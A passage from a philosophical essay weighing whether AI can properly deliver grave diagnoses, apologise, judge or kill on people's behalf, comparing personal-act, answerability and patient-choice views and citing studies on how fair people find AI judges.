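A hospital can avoid most of this by saying that AI was used and by cutting the sentences that claim a feeling. "Many people find news like this overwhelming" is true whoever or whatever produces it. Montemayor and colleagues accept that patients who know what they are using might benefit from an AI that works like a smart journal and helps them reflect on their feelings, though they object to calling it empathy. Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, in *In praise of empathic AI*, are more hopeful, and propose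 that AI's expressions of empathy could improve people's welfare. Jason D'Cruz is an author of both that article and the paper on chatbot apologies. The two positions are compatible, since words that don't amount to sympathy may still do someone good. (How much people mark down words that they know came from a machine is an empirical question, and Festor, Snels and Kleinberg (2026), in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems*, found little sign of a penalty.)

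If a hospital is honest about using AI, the argument that it wrongs patients depends on its having a duty to provide a person. *The Fundamental Fallacy of "Empathic AI"* argues that patients are entitled to expect mutual recognition when they see a clinician, and that chatbots can't provide it. An essay in Stuff (2024) goes further, arguing that denying people recognition by another subject treats them as mere objects, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody really listens to them. This criticism fits some hospitals better than others, since a manager who uses AI at night because she can't find enough doctors may think it matters a great deal whether somebody listens.

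It is also unclear what the duty would require. Nobody can feel sorrow on demand, so the duty can't be to feel it. Montemayor and colleagues point out that people can't simply choose to share another person's feelings, but they can choose to pay attention and try to imagine the other's situation, and the feeling often follows. A tired doctor can fulfil a duty to pay attention. The most defensible version of the personal-act view may therefore be that a hospital owes the attention of a person to a patient whose life has just changed, though that person need not deliver the news.

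### Six acts

How much is lost by delegating depends on how much of an act's value comes from the attitude behind it.

If a surgeon leaves a swab inside a patient, the patient has a claim to an apology from that surgeon. An AI can't supply it, but neither can a colleague, because the colleague isn't to blame. The hospital can apologise, but only for its own part. The objection is therefore to delegating the apology at all, whether to a machine or to a person.

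Anyone who is sorry can offer condolences. In 2023 Vanderbilt University sent students a message about a mass shooting at another university, with a note that ChatGPT had helped to write it, and later apologised. The Prindle Institute (2023) found nothing objectionable in the wording. It argued that the lack of a human author was not the main concern, since an administrator normally drafts such a letter from earlier ones and colleagues then edit it lightly. On the personal-act view, the main question is whether anybody in the office meant the message. Staff could have meant it and still used ChatGPT, but the students had little reason to think that anybody meant it.

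Sparks argues in *Can't Buy Me Love* that attitudes such as gratitude and admiration are responses to particular kinds of reason, so nobody can admire a man just because he handed over cash. When two philosophers offered to sell acknowledgements in their book, Sparks thought a bought one was not the kind he would want. A shop's automatic thank-you email has the same defect, but few people mind, because few were hoping for the shop's gratitude.

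A fan letter is a harder case. According to a University of Edinburgh course sheet, Google ran an advertisement during the 2024 Olympics in which a father uses its Gemini system to write his daughter's letter to the hurdler Sydney McLaughlin-Levrone, then withdrew the advertisement from television after an outcry. The Bullshit Machines, an online course, objects that an Olympian wants a child's genuine enthusiasm. But the girl in the advertisement is enthusiastic, though she doesn't do the work of finding words for her enthusiasm. That is a loss to her more than to the hurdler, and it is similar to the loss Rousse fears for doctors.

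The personal-act view is at least as convincing for sitting with the dying, which needs no words, as it is for apologies. During the pandemic, some intensive care units put a latex glove filled with warm water into the hands of isolated patients. Wagner's *Why care resists coding* (2026) reports that a study found better oxygen levels and lower blood pressure after this, though it made no comparison with a human hand. In another experiment, people found it more relaxing to hold a partner's hand than a rubber one. Suppose a better glove were just as relaxing as a partner's hand. It would be good to give one to a patient whom nobody could visit, but nobody would say that the glove had kept him company, and a family that sent the glove instead of coming would not have sat with him.

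*Disclosure of a grave diagnosis.* In TIME, doctors imagine a 49-year-old woman who gets an email telling her to call a number and enter a six-digit code. A computer-generated voice tells her that she has ovarian cancer and that it has spread, and another explains her prognosis and treatment options. She drops the phone in tears, with nobody there to comfort her or answer her questions. The scene is horrifying partly because the service is bad. If the voice answered every question for as long as she liked, the remaining problem would be that she is alone. A nurse could sit with her while the machine explained the scan. The example is therefore a stronger argument against leaving her alone with the machine than against letting it state the facts.

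*What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) makes a related distinction between medical uses. In some, the system only needs to assist the patient. In others, such as therapy and long-term treatment for chronic illness, many believe it is critical that the patient feels truly cared for.

Nothing is lost if a machine tells someone that their cholesterol is normal, because the message doesn't need to express any attitude. The same is true of most test results. But a medically minor result may still matter to the patient. A woman who has spent two weeks dreading a biopsy result may want someone to be glad with her when it is benign.

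### Scripts, interpreters and greeting cards

Doctors also use other people's words, and may say the SPIKES line "I can see how upsetting this is to you" to four families in a week. *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* adds that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. Saying that AI can't be empathic because it can't feel therefore holds it to a stricter standard than clinicians.

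The reply is that a script fixes the words but not the speaker's attitude. Couples who repeat the standard wedding vows still marry each other, and a doctor can mean a sentence that she learned on a course. If she doesn't mean it, the patient gets the lesser act. Ashktorab and colleagues similarly put a telephone operator's scripted "sorry for the delay" in the same category as the bank's recording. But this reply implies that the more often doctors say these things without meaning them, the less a patient can expect to lose when a machine says them instead.

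Interpreters are easier for the personal-act view to explain. When an interpreter says "I'm so sorry" in Spanish on a doctor's behalf, the sorrow is the doctor's, and everyone in the room knows it. The interpreter only voices the words, a role Goffman calls the animator. A letter likewise expresses its writer's regret. The view can also allow AI in these roles. A doctor who has the system translate what she wants to say, or who reads and edits its draft and stands behind the result, is still expressing something of her own.

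Greeting cards are a harder test, because the sender neither wrote the verse nor asked for it. The Perfect Response, a blog about rhetoric, says it is hard to make off-the-shelf sentiments one's own, whereas even a brief note is "also a piece of us". The Common Reader's *Writing is Like Making Love* reports a similar worry about AI, that people undermine their authenticity each time they have it write a birthday card. If this worry were decisive, it would condemn printed cards too. People accept a printed card because somebody thought of them, chose it and signed it. If software picked, signed and posted cards to everyone in an address book, nobody would have thought of the recipients, even though the cards would look the same.

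Delegating such acts to AI can also harm people who do them sincerely. *Markets, Interpersonal Practices, and Signal Distortion* argues that caring and esteem rely on behaviour that works as a signal, and that buying and selling that behaviour would distort the signal. AI could have a similar effect even when no one pays. A long, thoughtful letter used to be evidence that its writer had spent an evening on it. Once AI can produce one in seconds, a friend who did spend the evening will find it harder to show.

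### Changing what the act means

Perhaps hearing grave news from a machine feels like an insult only because people now interpret it as one. Brennan and Jaworski's *Markets without Symbolic Limits* (2015) gives the best-known argument of this type, about buying and selling. Critics of kidney markets, for instance, say that these markets express disrespect for the body. Brennan and Jaworski answer that the meaning of a sale is a social convention, and that people should judge conventions by the harm they cause. If a culture regarded anaesthesia as contempt for a divine will, its patients would suffer needlessly until the convention changed. Similarly, if kidney sales saved many lives and were objectionable only because they looked disrespectful, the problem would be the convention that makes them look that way.

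The argument transfers easily to hospitals. Suppose AI could tell patients their results days earlier and more clearly, and the only objection was that being told by a machine "means" the patient doesn't matter. The argument implies that people should then stop taking it to mean that.

Jonker (2019), in *The Meaning of a Market and the Meaning of “Meaning”*, distinguishes two kinds of meaning. Smoke on the horizon can mean fire, because fire causes smoke. It can also mean war, if two tribes have agreed on the signal. Jonker says that smoke *indicates* fire and *expresses* a call to war, and that only what it expresses can be revised. This creates a dilemma for critics who object to what a practice means. If they object to what it expresses, people can change the convention. Otherwise they object to what it indicates, in which case the real objection is to the thing indicated, and talk about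 meaning adds nothing.

Having a machine deliver a prognosis may express indifference, but people could change the convention that gives it that meaning. It may also indicate that no person took the time to be with the patient, and no change in convention can alter that. Defenders of the personal-act view should be content with the second half of Jonker's dilemma, since they object to the person's absence rather than to what it expresses.

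Two other replies to Brennan and Jaworski are less useful here. Layman (2016) argues in *Expressive Objections to Markets* that an act can be disrespectful without symbolising disrespect. A cruel joke at one's mother's expense would still be disrespectful in a culture that admired such jokes as a mark of independence. Brennan (2016) answered that he and Jaworski could not tell how this differed from the objections they had already dealt with. I think the joke does show a difference, but it does so because the person telling it is being cruel, and a hospital that turns to AI because it is short of doctors isn't being cruel to anyone.

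Sparks claims that people who keep buying a substitute for love or admiration show that they prefer it to the real thing, whatever the local conventions. He concedes that a purchase shows much less when the real thing is unavailable. By the same reasoning, using AI when doctors are available reveals something about a hospital's priorities, but using it because no doctor can come until Friday reveals very little.

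Convention still has some influence, because it helps determine when people expect an attitude at all. Nobody expects sorrow from a pathologist's written report. If patients heard every prognosis from a machine, they might stop expecting sorrow there too, and would no longer feel its absence. Montemayor and colleagues fear that people will stop expecting others to respond to suffering with real human empathy. Wagner likewise warns that following the correct procedure could come to count as good care. Brennan and Jaworski would presumably ask what harm the old expectation does. It does some harm if patients wait for a doctor who then says the expected words badly. But unlike a taboo on anaesthesia, it also gives people a reason to go and sit with someone who is frightened.

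### A mind or a human being

The third step of the argument is about current AI. If a later system really hoped for a good result and was sorry when none came, the argument would not apply to it. The view would then be that some acts need a mind of the right kind, and "person" would no longer mean "human".

Some philosophers have become less sure that machines will always be excluded from such acts. According to Jelinek's *Can AI Scale Ethics?*, Markus Gabriel used to hold that a model of thinking is no more thinking than a map is a territory. He now says the comparison doesn't hold for every model, because a model aircraft is still an aircraft. But even a system that thinks might not feel anything, and the argument for requiring a person depends on feeling.

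Montemayor and colleagues try to rule out future systems too. They say their objection doesn't depend on consciousness, since giving empathy requires no special inner experience, only attention to the other person, motivated by concern. They then say even a conscious machine with a human-like design would lack this motivation, because it is "an essentially social and emotional phenomenon". This is the least convincing part of their paper. If such a machine had emotions and lived among people, it is hard to see what it would lack except a biological body.

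Wagner notes that AI doesn't itself depend on others or need their care. By contrast, a person who sits with a dying man will also die, and both of them know it. That shared knowledge may be something else that only a human can offer. Some patients might find it the most important thing about the visit, but others have been glad of the company of a dog, which, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't know that it will die.

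Even an AI that grieved for its patients might be unable to take responsibility for what it told them. *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026) argues that when someone's life or liberty is at stake, a moral agent must take responsibility for the decision. People demand this of judges and soldiers, even those who feel nothing.

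## The view that people are owed someone who can answer for the act

On the answerability view, a man sentenced to prison is owed a human being who chose his sentence for reasons and who must defend them if he asks. A judge who gives him twelve years needs a reason for choosing twelve over eight, and sympathy can't replace it. Her sentence is proper if the evidence and the law support it, even if she feels no sympathy for him or dislikes him.

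This claim rests on the man's standing as a person with his own opinion about how others should treat him. Somebody is about to do something serious to him, probably against his will. The view therefore applies mainly to acts like sentencing, killing in war and stopping medical treatment. It hardly applies to condolences, since nobody has to justify them.

Suppose an unconscious man has spent three weeks on a ventilator, and an AI system correctly puts his chance of leaving hospital alive at 2%. Someone still has to decide whether that chance is high enough to continue treatment. When his sister hears that treatment will stop, she may say that he would have wanted to take the chance, and she will expect whoever made the decision to reconsider or explain why they won't. If the AI also made the decision, it might explain it to her very well, but supporters of the answerability view would say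 that she still has nobody to hold accountable for it.

### Acting for the right reasons

Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015), in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*, apply a similar idea to weapons that choose their own targets. One of their objections is about competence, since they argue that nobody can reduce moral judgement to rules for a computer to follow. Their other objection applies even to a weapon that never makes a mistake, because it still wouldn't act for the right reasons. On the accounts they draw on, an agent acting for a reason must have some attitude towards that reason, such as believing that it counts in favour of the act. They think machines have no such attitudes.

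Purves and colleagues support this with two imaginary soldiers. One is a sociopath who kills only legitimate targets but is unmoved by any moral reason for or against killing them. The other is a racist who obeys the laws of war but enlisted to kill people of the enemy's race. Many people would object to sending either man, even if he killed only people a decent soldier would also have killed. An autonomous weapon is more like the sociopath, since it has no hatred. Armies can't screen out every sociopath, but Purves and colleagues think a policy of deploying large numbers of them would be much worse, and they see the use of autonomous weapons as a similar policy.

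Unease about the sociopath may come partly from doubt that he would follow the rules when nobody was watching, which is hard to set aside even when a philosopher says he always obeys. The enemy may also have no complaint about the sociopath's motives. Purves and colleagues appeal to the requirement, which they trace to Augustine, that those who fight a just war must have the right intention. That looks more like a standard for soldiers than something they owe to the people they shoot.

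Purves and colleagues accept the awkward consequence that their objection would apply to a smart landmine that could recognise and spare civilians, but not to an ordinary landmine, which doesn't choose its targets. They reply that their objection is only one moral reason among others, and that the smart mine would be morally better in that it spares civilians. They also allow that autonomous weapons might be justified if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers. Their argument therefore opposes delegating a killing when a machine performs only as well as a soldier, but it can be outweighed when the machine performs much better.

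### Judges who could be defendants

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, the law professors Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) argue that in a democracy, the people who make decisions should be open to having such decisions made about them. A juror who convicts a man knows that a jury could one day try her, but an AI system faces no such prospect, however accurate it is. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson say the legal system will be ready for robot judges when it has robot defendants. They expect the more usual defence of human judgement, that people catch errors machines miss, to "wear thin" as technology improves.

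Brennan-Marquez and Henderson admit that this was not the historical reason for jury trials, though they think it is among the best reasons to keep them. Their argument fits some other courts less well. An immigration judge who is a citizen will never face deportation, yet few people conclude that only non-citizens should hear these cases. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson could answer that deportation isn't a case of self-rule, because the people facing it have no vote. But then their argument wouldn't exclude AI from immigration courts, where a mistake can be as grave as in a criminal trial.

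Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, replies that exchangeable roles serve further goals, which AI judges might achieve in other ways. For example, if the goal is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would find intolerable themselves, a system could achieve it by never imposing such punishments, even though it could never go to prison itself. This reply works only if exchangeable roles are valuable solely for what they achieve, so someone who thinks that being judged by an equal matters in itself will reject it.

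In a later article, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) add that exchangeable roles make mercy easier, and that nobody can automate mercy even in principle. A machine could take two years off a sentence, but presumably it couldn't look at the defendant, think that it might have ended up in his place, and spare him punishment he deserved.

In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, argues that mercy is a poor basis for such a right because nobody is entitled to mercy. But a defendant might still have a right to a judge who is capable of mercy, just as someone who buys a raffle ticket has a right to a draw but not to the prize. Huq's other objection is harder to answer. Mercy has become rare in criminal justice, and he doubts that algorithmic decisions are the place to revive it.

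### Process and public office

Even if an AI would write the same judgment as a human judge, word for word, the process behind it may still matter. In *The Rule of Algorithm and the Rule of Law*, Tasioulas (2023) argues that debates about AI judges have focused too much on output, such as whether decisions conform to the law, and neglected process. He considers AI that would replace appeal judges rather than assist them. He names three values of process: explainability, answerability and reciprocity. He doesn't think these values settle the question by themselves.

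Explainability looks the easiest for AI to provide, since an AI judge could give fuller reasons than a busy human. Answerability is harder, because it requires someone who accepts the decision as her own and can be criticised for it. Reciprocity depends on the relation between judge and litigant. The legal theorist Lon Fuller wrote that adjudication gives the affected party a distinctive way to take part, by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. He thought the procedure loses its integrity if nobody can respond to those arguments. An AI system that changes its decision in response to a good argument does respond in one sense, but people dispute whether anyone has heard the litigant.

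Avihay Dorfman and Alon Harel reach a related conclusion from an argument against privatisation. They hold that only public officials can perform some acts, above all punishment. If a landlord locks a burglar in his cellar for as long as a court would have imprisoned him, the burglar suffers just as much, but the state hasn't punished him. Officials can act in the state's name because they defer to the public's view of what to do, as political institutions express it, rather than their own.

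This argument supports requiring a human less than it first seems to. A ministry could give an AI more detailed instructions than it gives any prison officer, and the AI might follow them more faithfully. If deference is what makes an act public, the main concern should be who controls the system, and a court would find it harder to justify renting an AI judge from a private company than building its own. Defenders could reply that deferring means understanding whom one serves and choosing to obey, which brings back the claim that machines can't act for reasons.

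In *What Machines Shouldn't Do*, the philosopher Scott Robbins argues against giving machines evaluative decisions, such as whether someone is suspicious or deserves something. People can check a forecast against what happens, but they have no comparable way to check an evaluation, and they lose some control over their own standards when they delegate evaluations. In the ventilator case, this limit would let an AI estimate the 2% but not decide whether 2% is enough. Like Moor's limit on computers choosing our basic values, it is hard to keep to, because even the 2% depends on whether a man who goes straight to a nursing home and never wakes counts as having left hospital alive.

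### The person who switches it on

A natural reply is that a human can always answer for what an AI does, because a human chose to use it. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher whose work Purves and colleagues discuss, denies this for autonomous weapons. If one killed a civilian by mistake, he argues, it might be unfair to blame either the commander or the programmers, since none of them chose that killing. But we also hold people responsible for the risks they accept. A commander who releases a weapon knowing that one in a thousand of its targets will be a civilian can answer for accepting that risk.

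In the ventilator case, the hospital's director can explain why it uses the system, pay damages if it fails, and stop using it. But if the sister asks why treatment stopped for *her brother*, the director can only repeat the reasons the system gave. Ministers are often in a similar position when they answer in parliament for officials they have never met, but they can at least find the official and ask.

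The director could do better by reading the system's reasons before Thursday. If she agreed with them and would have overruled the system otherwise, she made the decision and used the AI only for advice. If she would have signed whatever it produced, she is closer to a press officer announcing a decision she didn't make. The doctor who sits on the bed and recites a prognosis he hasn't checked is in the same position, because he can answer for trusting the system but not for the prognosis.

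Answerability of this kind takes time, because the person has to form their own view. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that algorithms aren't ready for the emotional and moral considerations involved in decisions about people, and that automation shifts attention towards whatever can be counted. But they also observe that humans often do badly when they review an algorithm's output. Requiring a human to check each decision might therefore preserve answerability but lead to more mistakes.

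### Whether human decisions are any better

Huq looks for a general justification for a right to a human decision and doesn't find one. He notes that people already shape every automated decision when they choose a system's goals and the data it learns from, so he concludes that the right must mean a right to human judgement *after* the machine has dealt with the case.

Several of Huq's doubts concern how human officials treat people now. Police stop people in the street, and the US Supreme Court declines to hear appeals, without giving reasons. Even Fuller, who put great weight on argument, accepted that a court can decide properly without stating its reasons. A defendant with no legal training may find a criminal court as baffling as an algorithm. Huq also rejects the idea that a human decision is always more respectful. A woman applying for welfare may have to describe her failings to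 a powerful stranger who dislikes her, and she might find it less degrading to deal with a machine.

Defenders of the answerability view can accept most of these examples and call them failures. If an official gives no reasons, a citizen can complain, and sometimes a court will agree. That reply works less well against the claim about dignity, because the woman in the welfare office would prefer that nobody looked at her, and she isn't asking for better reasons.

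Huq's strongest evidence comes from a case where human discretion was added. In 2005 the Supreme Court ruled that federal sentencing guidelines, which Huq treats as a very simple algorithm, no longer bound judges. Differences between judges' sentences then rose sharply, and in some places almost doubled. According to one study he cites, a defendant could get six months more if assigned to a harsh judge. That defendant has a person who can answer for his sentence, even though its length depended partly on which judge he happened to get.

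He also discusses Catherine Taylor, a woman in Arkansas who was refused housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. It took what the data scientist Cathy O'Neil called "one conscientious human being" to find the mistake. Huq sees two problems with relying on human review, even though Taylor's case seems to support it strongly. Reviewers also reverse correct decisions, and people with more money or education may be more likely to appeal. He thinks whether the system that assessed Taylor was flawed matters more than whether it got her case wrong. He would give people a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision".

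Huq's real disagreement with the answerability view is over cases where the system is as good as anyone could make it and still gets Taylor wrong. Huq can tell her that every system makes some errors and that this one makes fewer than people would. That is a good reason for having the system, but it isn't a reason for refusing *her*. A human official who looked at her file and refused her would at least have to claim that she was ineligible, and Taylor could show him that he was mistaken.

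Her complaint is strongest where the law leaves room for judgement. Huq notes that if a benefit depends only on age and income, there is nothing to discuss once those are correct. A judge who may choose a sentence of anywhere from five to fifteen years has much more to explain.

Insisting on a human may also leave other people worse off. Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people routinely prefer humans who perform worse to machines that perform better, and that this bias does harm. In 2018, under pressure from residents, Flint, Michigan, gave up a machine-learning tool that had been highly effective at locating defective water pipes. According to Huq, the city found far fewer once people made the choices instead. This harm doesn't arise if the human and the machine are assumed to perform equally well, but a real hospital or court would have to decide how many extra mistakes to accept in order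 to have a human who can answer for the act.

### An experiment with robot judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether ordinary Americans think a human judge is fairer than an algorithm. In September 2020, 1,710 people each read one story about a man who wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail on a drugs charge, or a lighter sentence for manslaughter. He lost in every version. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether anyone could trace how the decision was made. They described both the human and the algorithm as highly competent.

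Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7, and on average they rated algorithms 0.47 points lower than humans. A second experiment in March 2021, with 5,086 people and only the bail story, found a gap of 0.58 points, about a tenth of the scale's length. The first experiment did not clearly show a larger gap for manslaughter than for the camera, which is surprising if people object mainly to machines making grave moral decisions.

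In the bail experiment, a hearing raised ratings by 0.29 points and a traceable decision raised them by 0.30. Together these roughly equal the gap between the human and the algorithm, and an algorithm with both scored about as well as a human with neither. Chen and colleagues call this "algorithmic offsetting".

Hearings helped human judges too, so the gap between human and machine judges remained when both held one. It was about 0.52 without a hearing and 0.65 with one, though the increase could be due to chance. A machine judge caught up only when it held a hearing and the human judge didn't. That may matter a great deal in practice, since many people now get a human who never hears them, but it doesn't show that people are indifferent to who decides.

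The researchers also estimated the causes of the gap. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and whether John could voice his arguments for only 2%. These estimates depend on strong assumptions that the experiment couldn't check. If they are roughly right, much of the gap exists because people didn't believe the algorithm was as good, even though they had read that it was. That part should disappear if people believed the performance was equal. Only the rest of the gap could support the answerability view, and the researchers didn't ask participants whether someone could be called to account.

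"Traceable" here meant that a person could follow the method, like a flowchart, and see how much each factor counted. It didn't mean that John received reasons. Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-AI Fairness Gap*, directly studied the effect of giving reasons for decisions by public authorities. Sufficiently individual reasons raised the perceived fairness of automated decisions more than that of human decisions, and largely closed the gap between them. So the people in these studies seem to care about getting an answer, but may accept one from a machine.

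Adding a human had an even larger effect. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) tested this in two further experiments with 7,651 people, in which a human saw the algorithm's recommendation and had the final say. This eliminated the gap overall, even when the human barely examined the recommendation, but only narrowed it among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (Demir, Rose and colleagues, 2026), a smaller study, also found that people rated mixed decisions much like human ones.

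This result is awkward for the answerability view. A human who hardly looks at a case can't give her own reasons for the decision, yet her presence satisfies most people. Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which nominal oversight makes a flawed algorithm look legitimate. Either most people don't want what they are owed on this view, or they assume that a human with the final say has examined the case. The second explanation is plausible, because a person with the final say is supposed to do that. But all these experiments measure what people think is fair, mostly in stories about somebody else, and a defendant can have a right to a judge who reads his file even if the public wouldn't notice whether the judge had read it.

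### News that nobody decided

The arguments about judges and soldiers concern power that one person uses over another, and a true report of a scan involves very little of it. When a doctor tells a woman that her cancer has spread and she has a few weeks to live, the news can sound like a judge's sentence, but nobody chose this outcome, so nobody can justify it to her. She can ask how sure the doctors are, and she may know something that changes the prognosis, but there is no decision for her to appeal.

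However, the report also involves decisions, and its wording sometimes conceals them. "There is nothing more we can do" might mean that no treatment would work. It might also mean that a treatment has a small chance of working, but the doctors think it would make her last weeks miserable, or the hospital won't pay for it. In the last two cases, somebody has made a decision about her, and presenting it as news makes it harder for her to object. The same is true if someone has decided to hold back part of the prognosis because she seemed too frightened. On the answerability view, she has a claim to know that these are decisions and to speak to the person who made them.

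The person who answers for a decision doesn't have to deliver the news. Suppose a patient's consultant checks her scan, decides with colleagues against further chemotherapy, and has an AI tell her that evening. The AI gives her his name and an appointment on Thursday, when she can question the decision. The answerability view has little objection to this. It has a stronger objection if a kind doctor sits beside her and reads out a prognosis and a refusal of treatment that no human has examined. The personal-act view might well favour the kind doctor, if he is really paying attention to her.

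The views also differ on how long she can wait. Thursday may be soon enough to challenge the decision about chemotherapy, as long as she doesn't lose the chance of treatment by waiting, but if she needs somebody to sit with her, she needs them on Monday night.

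## The view that the person affected should choose

Only the woman can say whether she needs somebody with her on Monday night. Another patient with the same scan might want to read the result alone at home, where she can cry in private. On the choice view, a hospital that picks one arrangement for both women will fail one of them, when it could have asked each what she wanted.

Asking a patient matters even when the hospital could guess her choice correctly. Suppose software could always predict from a patient's records which messenger she would choose. Many patients would still want the hospital to ask them, for much the same reason that a town's residents would object if a forecast replaced their election.

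The view suits disclosing a diagnosis better than it suits some other tasks, such as sentencing. A defendant who could choose between a human judge and an AI system would presumably pick whichever gave shorter sentences, and his victim could fairly object. A diagnosis is mainly the patient's own business, although in Fremont, Quintana's granddaughter had to take in the news too.

### Preference limits and moral limits

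Susskind separates two reasons why work might stay with people once machines do it better. A *preference limit* exists where people would rather have a human do the task, as chess fans would rather watch people play although computers play better. A *moral limit* exists where people believe that a human ought to do it. He admits that the two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Asking what someone thinks about other people's choices helps. A man who merely prefers to hear bad news from his doctor won't mind if his neighbour hears hers from a machine. If he thinks doctors owe it to their patients to deliver such news themselves, he will mind, or will at least want to know that she understood what she was giving up.

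Susskind expects many preferences for human work to fade eventually. He doubts that people will always want a human doctor's diagnosis however good AI becomes, and he allows that they may come to like automated diagnosis. A moral limit can last longer, but only if it doesn't depend on results. He argues that if results matter even slightly, some level of AI performance will outweigh the reasons for keeping a person.

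Supporters of the choice view can accept all this. If patients stop wanting doctors to break news to them, hospitals can stop having doctors do it. But supporters think the preference matters morally while it lasts, because a hospital wrongs a patient if it could easily have asked her and didn't.

### People who choose the machine

The choice would matter little if everyone wanted a human to do the task. Most people may well want one for grave news. In *Patient Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, patients in focus groups rated their comfort with an AI-generated human announcing a new diagnosis at 1.68 out of 5, compared with 4.24 for AI that takes notes. But shame makes people want to avoid being seen, so some may prefer an AI for matters they are ashamed of.

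Researchers noticed this before AI could hold much of a conversation. In 2010 Bartneck, Bleeker and colleagues, in *The influence of robot anthropomorphism on the feelings of embarrassment*, found that Dutch students felt less embarrassed during a medical examination with a plain technical box than with a robot, though the study included no human examiner. Holthöwer and van Doorn (2022), in *Robots do not judge*, compared robots with people by having 98 students choose between a room with a person and a room with a robot to collect a free sample, which they had to ask for by name. The person had instructions to use the robot's exact words, in a monotone and with a neutral face, which made their performance close to equal. When the product was embarrassing, such as haemorrhoid cream or a chlamydia test, 75% of the students chose the robot, compared with 32% when it was something like hand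 cream.

Fear of judgement seems to explain much of this. In another of their experiments, 407 people imagined collecting antibiotics, some for a sexually transmitted disease and the rest for an ear infection. When the antibiotics were for the sexually transmitted disease, people who pictured a human pharmacist rated how judged they felt at 4.10 on a scale from 1 to 7, while those who pictured a robot rated it at 2.77. The ratings did not clearly differ for the ear infection. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025) describes a similar finding by Pickard and colleagues, whose participants disclosed shame more readily to a bodiless voice than to a human interviewer.

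People still have this reason now that AI can talk back. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked almost 1,900 people to recall a recent emotional experience and choose whether to tell an AI or a stranger about it. Across three samples, between 63% and 76% chose the AI. These participants expected slightly more emotional support from a human, but much less judgement from the AI.

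The researchers then randomly assigned many of them to a five-minute text conversation with an AI or a person, whatever they had chosen. Participants who had chosen AI rated a conversation with it well above one with a person. Those who had chosen a person mostly rated the two about the same, and were even a little more satisfied with the AI. This is a problem for defending choice by its effects, since granting the wish for a human did not make people measurably happier. However, the human was an untrained stranger, and supporters of choice could add that ignoring someone's wish may wrong her even if she enjoys the conversation.

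People don't always prefer a machine when they feel ashamed, either. In *Investigating Whether AI Will Replace Human Physicians*, Guo and Chen (2025) gave 249 people scenarios about a consultation for AIDS or heart disease. Participants trusted a human doctor's diagnosis more than an AI's, and the stigma of AIDS did not make them prefer AI. Guo and Chen suggest that the need for a sound diagnosis overrode concerns about privacy. It may also matter whether people are disclosing something embarrassing, as Holthöwer and van Doorn's students were, or finding something out, as these participants were. Someone might want to describe a rash to a machine but hear the diagnosis from a doctor.

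According to *Patient experience and psychologists' attitudes toward AI in psychological treatment*, patients with social anxiety valued that nobody could see them using an AI therapist, but felt that something was missing from the relationship. One said the AI seemed "cast in a mold".

### A right to refuse AI

The philosophers Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm have argued that patients may refuse AI diagnosis and insist that doctors do the work. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, justify this mainly as a political right. It lets patients act on their worries about what AI will do to society, provided that the worries are rational and that they could defend them in public debate. (This proviso would leave hospital staff deciding whose worries are rational.)

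They also see weaknesses in the right to refuse AI. A patient who refuses it loses whatever it does better, and as AI improves, more patients will be tempted to give up the right. So they add a right to a second opinion, which could come from another, independent AI system. They would also let patients choose a decision by AI alone if it is likely to turn out better than one involving people.

Not everybody thinks patients should have a say in how doctors reach their conclusions. A patient in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, a study about stroke, said that nobody asks patients whether a doctor may use a computer or what he may read. Temsah, Muaygil and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, take a middle position. They compare AI to a trainee who helps with an operation. Patients have a recognised interest in knowing who plays a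 real part in their care, but this doesn't give them control over every aid to a doctor's thinking.

Letting patients choose whether a doctor or AI tells them a diagnosis is easier to defend than letting them choose which one makes it. A patient who won't let AI examine her biopsy may get a less accurate result, and *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement* finds it unclear whether her right to refuse treatment covers this. If she only refuses to hear the result from AI, the diagnosis stays the same, but a doctor has to spend time telling her and she may wait longer.

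### When to ask

The hospital has to ask the question before it has the result. If it asks only patients with bad results how they would like to hear them, they will know the result is bad as soon as they see the question.

Suppose a clinic takes biopsies from 1,000 women, of whom 200 have cancer (these numbers are invented). It sends the question to all 200 and to 80 others whose results are benign but complicated. A woman who receives it can work out that her chance of having cancer has risen from 20% to 71%, and she may be alone with her phone when she does. The other 720 women can conclude from not being asked that they don't have cancer.

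The clinic could avoid revealing a patient's result by asking all 1,000 women for their choice in the same words at the same hour. But if a nurse calls, she might know the patient's result but not tell her, and if a machine asks, patients have to deal with a machine even if they didn't want to. It is simpler to ask when the doctor orders the test, or on admission, as Selinger and Caplan propose for video calls.

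Asking patients early still leaves a problem. Many people would probably like an instant automatic message if the result is benign and a call from a doctor if it is cancer. But a patient who has chosen this learns the result when she sees the doctor's name on her phone. She may learn it even sooner, when the automatic message doesn't arrive on time. The clinic could prevent this by telling everyone on Thursday, but then 800 women without cancer would wait until Thursday so that the other 200 couldn't guess. It could allow each patient only one messenger, whatever the result, but then doctors would spend many hours telling people that they are well. Or it could accept that some patients will guess. SPIKES recommends a warning before bad news, and a doctor's call is a kind of warning. That is tolerable if the explanation follows in seconds, but not if the patient spends three days waiting for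 the call.

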